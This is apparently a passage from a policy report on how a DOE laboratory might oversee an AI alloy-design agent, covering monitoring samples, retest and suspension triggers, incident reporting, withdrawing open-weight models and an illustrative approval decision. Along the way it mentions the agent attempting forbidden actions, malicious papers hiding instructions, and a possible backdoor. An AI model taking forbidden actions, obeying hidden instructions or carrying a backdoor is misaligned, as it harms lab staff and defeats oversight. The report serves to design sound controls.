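M-25-21 probably does not bind the contractors that run laboratories, but its practices are useful, and DOE could add them to the contracts. The pre-deployment tests would be those that support the four claims in the assurance case. The other practices take up more of the laboratory's time after approval.

*Monitoring* has to include thorough checks of a sample of runs, because serious errors may not be visible in the final recipe. Suppose, for illustration, that the alloy agent does 20 runs a week, and staff pick 2 at random, open the input files and repeat the calculations. If something raises the serious error rate from 2% to 10%, staff would have to check 29 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one serious error (1 − 0.9<sup>29</sup> ≈ 0.95). That would take more than 14 weeks, and the agent would make about 29 serious errors in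 that time. Checking 10 runs a week would cut the time to about three weeks and the number of errors to about six.

Finding one error in 29 checks would not prove that the error rate had risen, because there would be a 44% chance of finding at least one even at the old rate. To make a change easier to see, the laboratory could also give the agent the same 50 past requests, with known answers, every month. It would expect about one error at the old rate and five at the higher rate.

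*Training* should teach scientists what the agent does badly, how to read its records and how to stop it. Each new user could practise on ten recipes, three of which have known faults. Anyone who missed the faults would need more practice before approving real recipes.

*Human oversight* takes time that the laboratory has to pay for. If the agent produces 40 recipes a week and a proper check takes half an hour, checking takes 20 hours a week. If the laboratory allows only five hours, each recipe gets less than eight minutes. The checkers also need to be able to reject a recipe without getting into trouble for delaying the project.

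### When to retest and when to suspend

Before approving the system, the laboratory should decide what will trigger a retest or a suspension, because people find it harder to stop a system they have come to depend on. The table gives suitable triggers for the alloy agent.

| Trigger | Immediate action | Evidence needed before normal use |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Keep using the old version; suspend the agent if the old version is no longer available | New tests for all four claims |
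| New tool or wider permissions | Leave the tool disconnected and the permissions unchanged | New hazard and security tests, and reliability runs that use the change |
| Changed use, such as a seventh element | Refuse the new requests | A revised use statement and tests on the new kind of alloy |
| Blocked attempt at a forbidden action | Stop that run | A review of the records; suspension if attempts are more common than the approved limit |
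| More errors than expected | Return to trial conditions | An explanation and a new sample of runs |
| Serious incident | Stop every copy and save the records | A known cause, a tested repair and the outside reviewer's agreement |
| End of the approval period | Stop using the agent | A review of the year's results and any tests that are out of date |

A new model version needs a full retest even if it gets better benchmark scores, because it may have become worse at something the benchmark does not measure. The 124 reliability runs would take 248,000 node-hours if the agent used its full allowance, and testing a new version every month would take almost 3 million node-hours a year. The laboratory would do better to freeze one open-weight version and replace it once a year, or sooner if someone finds a serious fault in it.

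New information can also make old tests unreliable, even if the system has not changed. For example, someone might publish a new way to hide instructions in papers. Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft, a licensed auditor would have seven days to report that an earlier finding was no longer valid. The laboratory's outside reviewer should have a similar duty.

The draft's deadlines for reporting incidents are too long for a laboratory with robots. Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it created an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A laboratory should stop the equipment at once and tell the approving official the same day. It should then quickly warn other laboratories that use the same model, because the same fault may affect them.

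The laboratory should also report incidents that happen during tests. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). That could exclude the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test but harmed a real company.

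Near misses, such as a dangerous command that the furnace controller blocked, are worth reporting too. Staff will hide them if every report leads to blame or a long suspension, so the laboratory should reserve long suspensions for serious incidents and repeated failures.

### What can be withdrawn once weights are public

DOE can withdraw a model from its own gateway quickly by cancelling the keys and disconnecting the tools. If laboratories have downloaded copies, DOE can order them to stop using the model, but it needs a register of who has it. The register should also cover retrained versions, which may have the same fault under a different name.

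DOE could also publish the cryptographic hash of a withdrawn model, so that laboratory servers block it. This would stop people from using the exact file by accident, but not from loading an altered copy.

Outside its laboratories, DOE can withdraw future updates, technical support, access to its datasets and its endorsement, but not the copies other people already have or the knowledge in them. A shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act would have the same limit, since the company that made a model cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. A public warning would help honest users, but attackers might also learn from it which version to look for. DOE should therefore offer a repaired version with the warning if it can, and leave out details that would help someone exploit the fault.

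Withdrawing a system does not correct its earlier work, so the laboratory would still have to trace every affected recipe through its linked records, repeat the important calculations and tell anyone who had received the alloys.

### A decision on the alloy agent

After finding the problems described in earlier sections, the imaginary laboratory changes the agent so that it can report failure and must stop after a blocked action, then repeats the tests. All results here are illustrative. The agent attempts nothing forbidden on 300 ordinary requests and 300 impossible ones. It makes serious undetected errors in 2 of 124 complete runs, which is just good enough. None of 300 new malicious papers succeeds, and staff confirm that the agent's account cannot reach other projects.

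The correctness claim fails because the agent's error ranges would have to extend 22% either side of its predictions to include 90% of the measured strengths of the alloys it recommends most strongly. The claim allows only 15%. The official therefore refuses to approve the original use.

The team proposes a more modest use, in which the agent suggests alloys to try but does not predict their strength. The team now claims that the agent finds more strong alloys than a simple computer search with the same furnace budget. The laboratory makes 40 alloys suggested by each, and 18 of the agent's reach the target strength, compared with 8 of the search's. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20, so the agent probably does better, but how much better is uncertain.

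DOE chooses a team from another laboratory to review the case. The reviewers see all the failed runs, repeat ten of the strength measurements and add their own objections. They leave two objections open, that the model could contain a backdoor and that the scientists who check recipes may become less careful over time.

The head of the laboratory's safety office approves a trial of 12 weeks and up to 60 recipes. Only one copy of the agent may run at a time, and the furnace may run only while a technician is present. One scientist checks each recipe, and another repeats the main calculations. The trial stops if any action gets past the restrictions or if staff find a third serious error. At the end, the head of the safety office goes over the results with the outside reviewers and decides whether to allow regular use.

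The decision would change if the reviewers found that 12 of the agent's 18 strong alloys, and their strengths, were already in its collection of papers. The agent would then have found only 6 strong alloys among the other 28, or 21%. If all 8 strong alloys from the simple search were new, the search's success rate would be 20%, and there would be no good evidence that the agent was better at finding new alloys. The official should then refuse the trial, because the laboratory would be accepting the furnace hazard and a possible backdoor without a demonstrated benefit. The team could apply again after comparing the agent with the search on alloys that do not appear in the papers.
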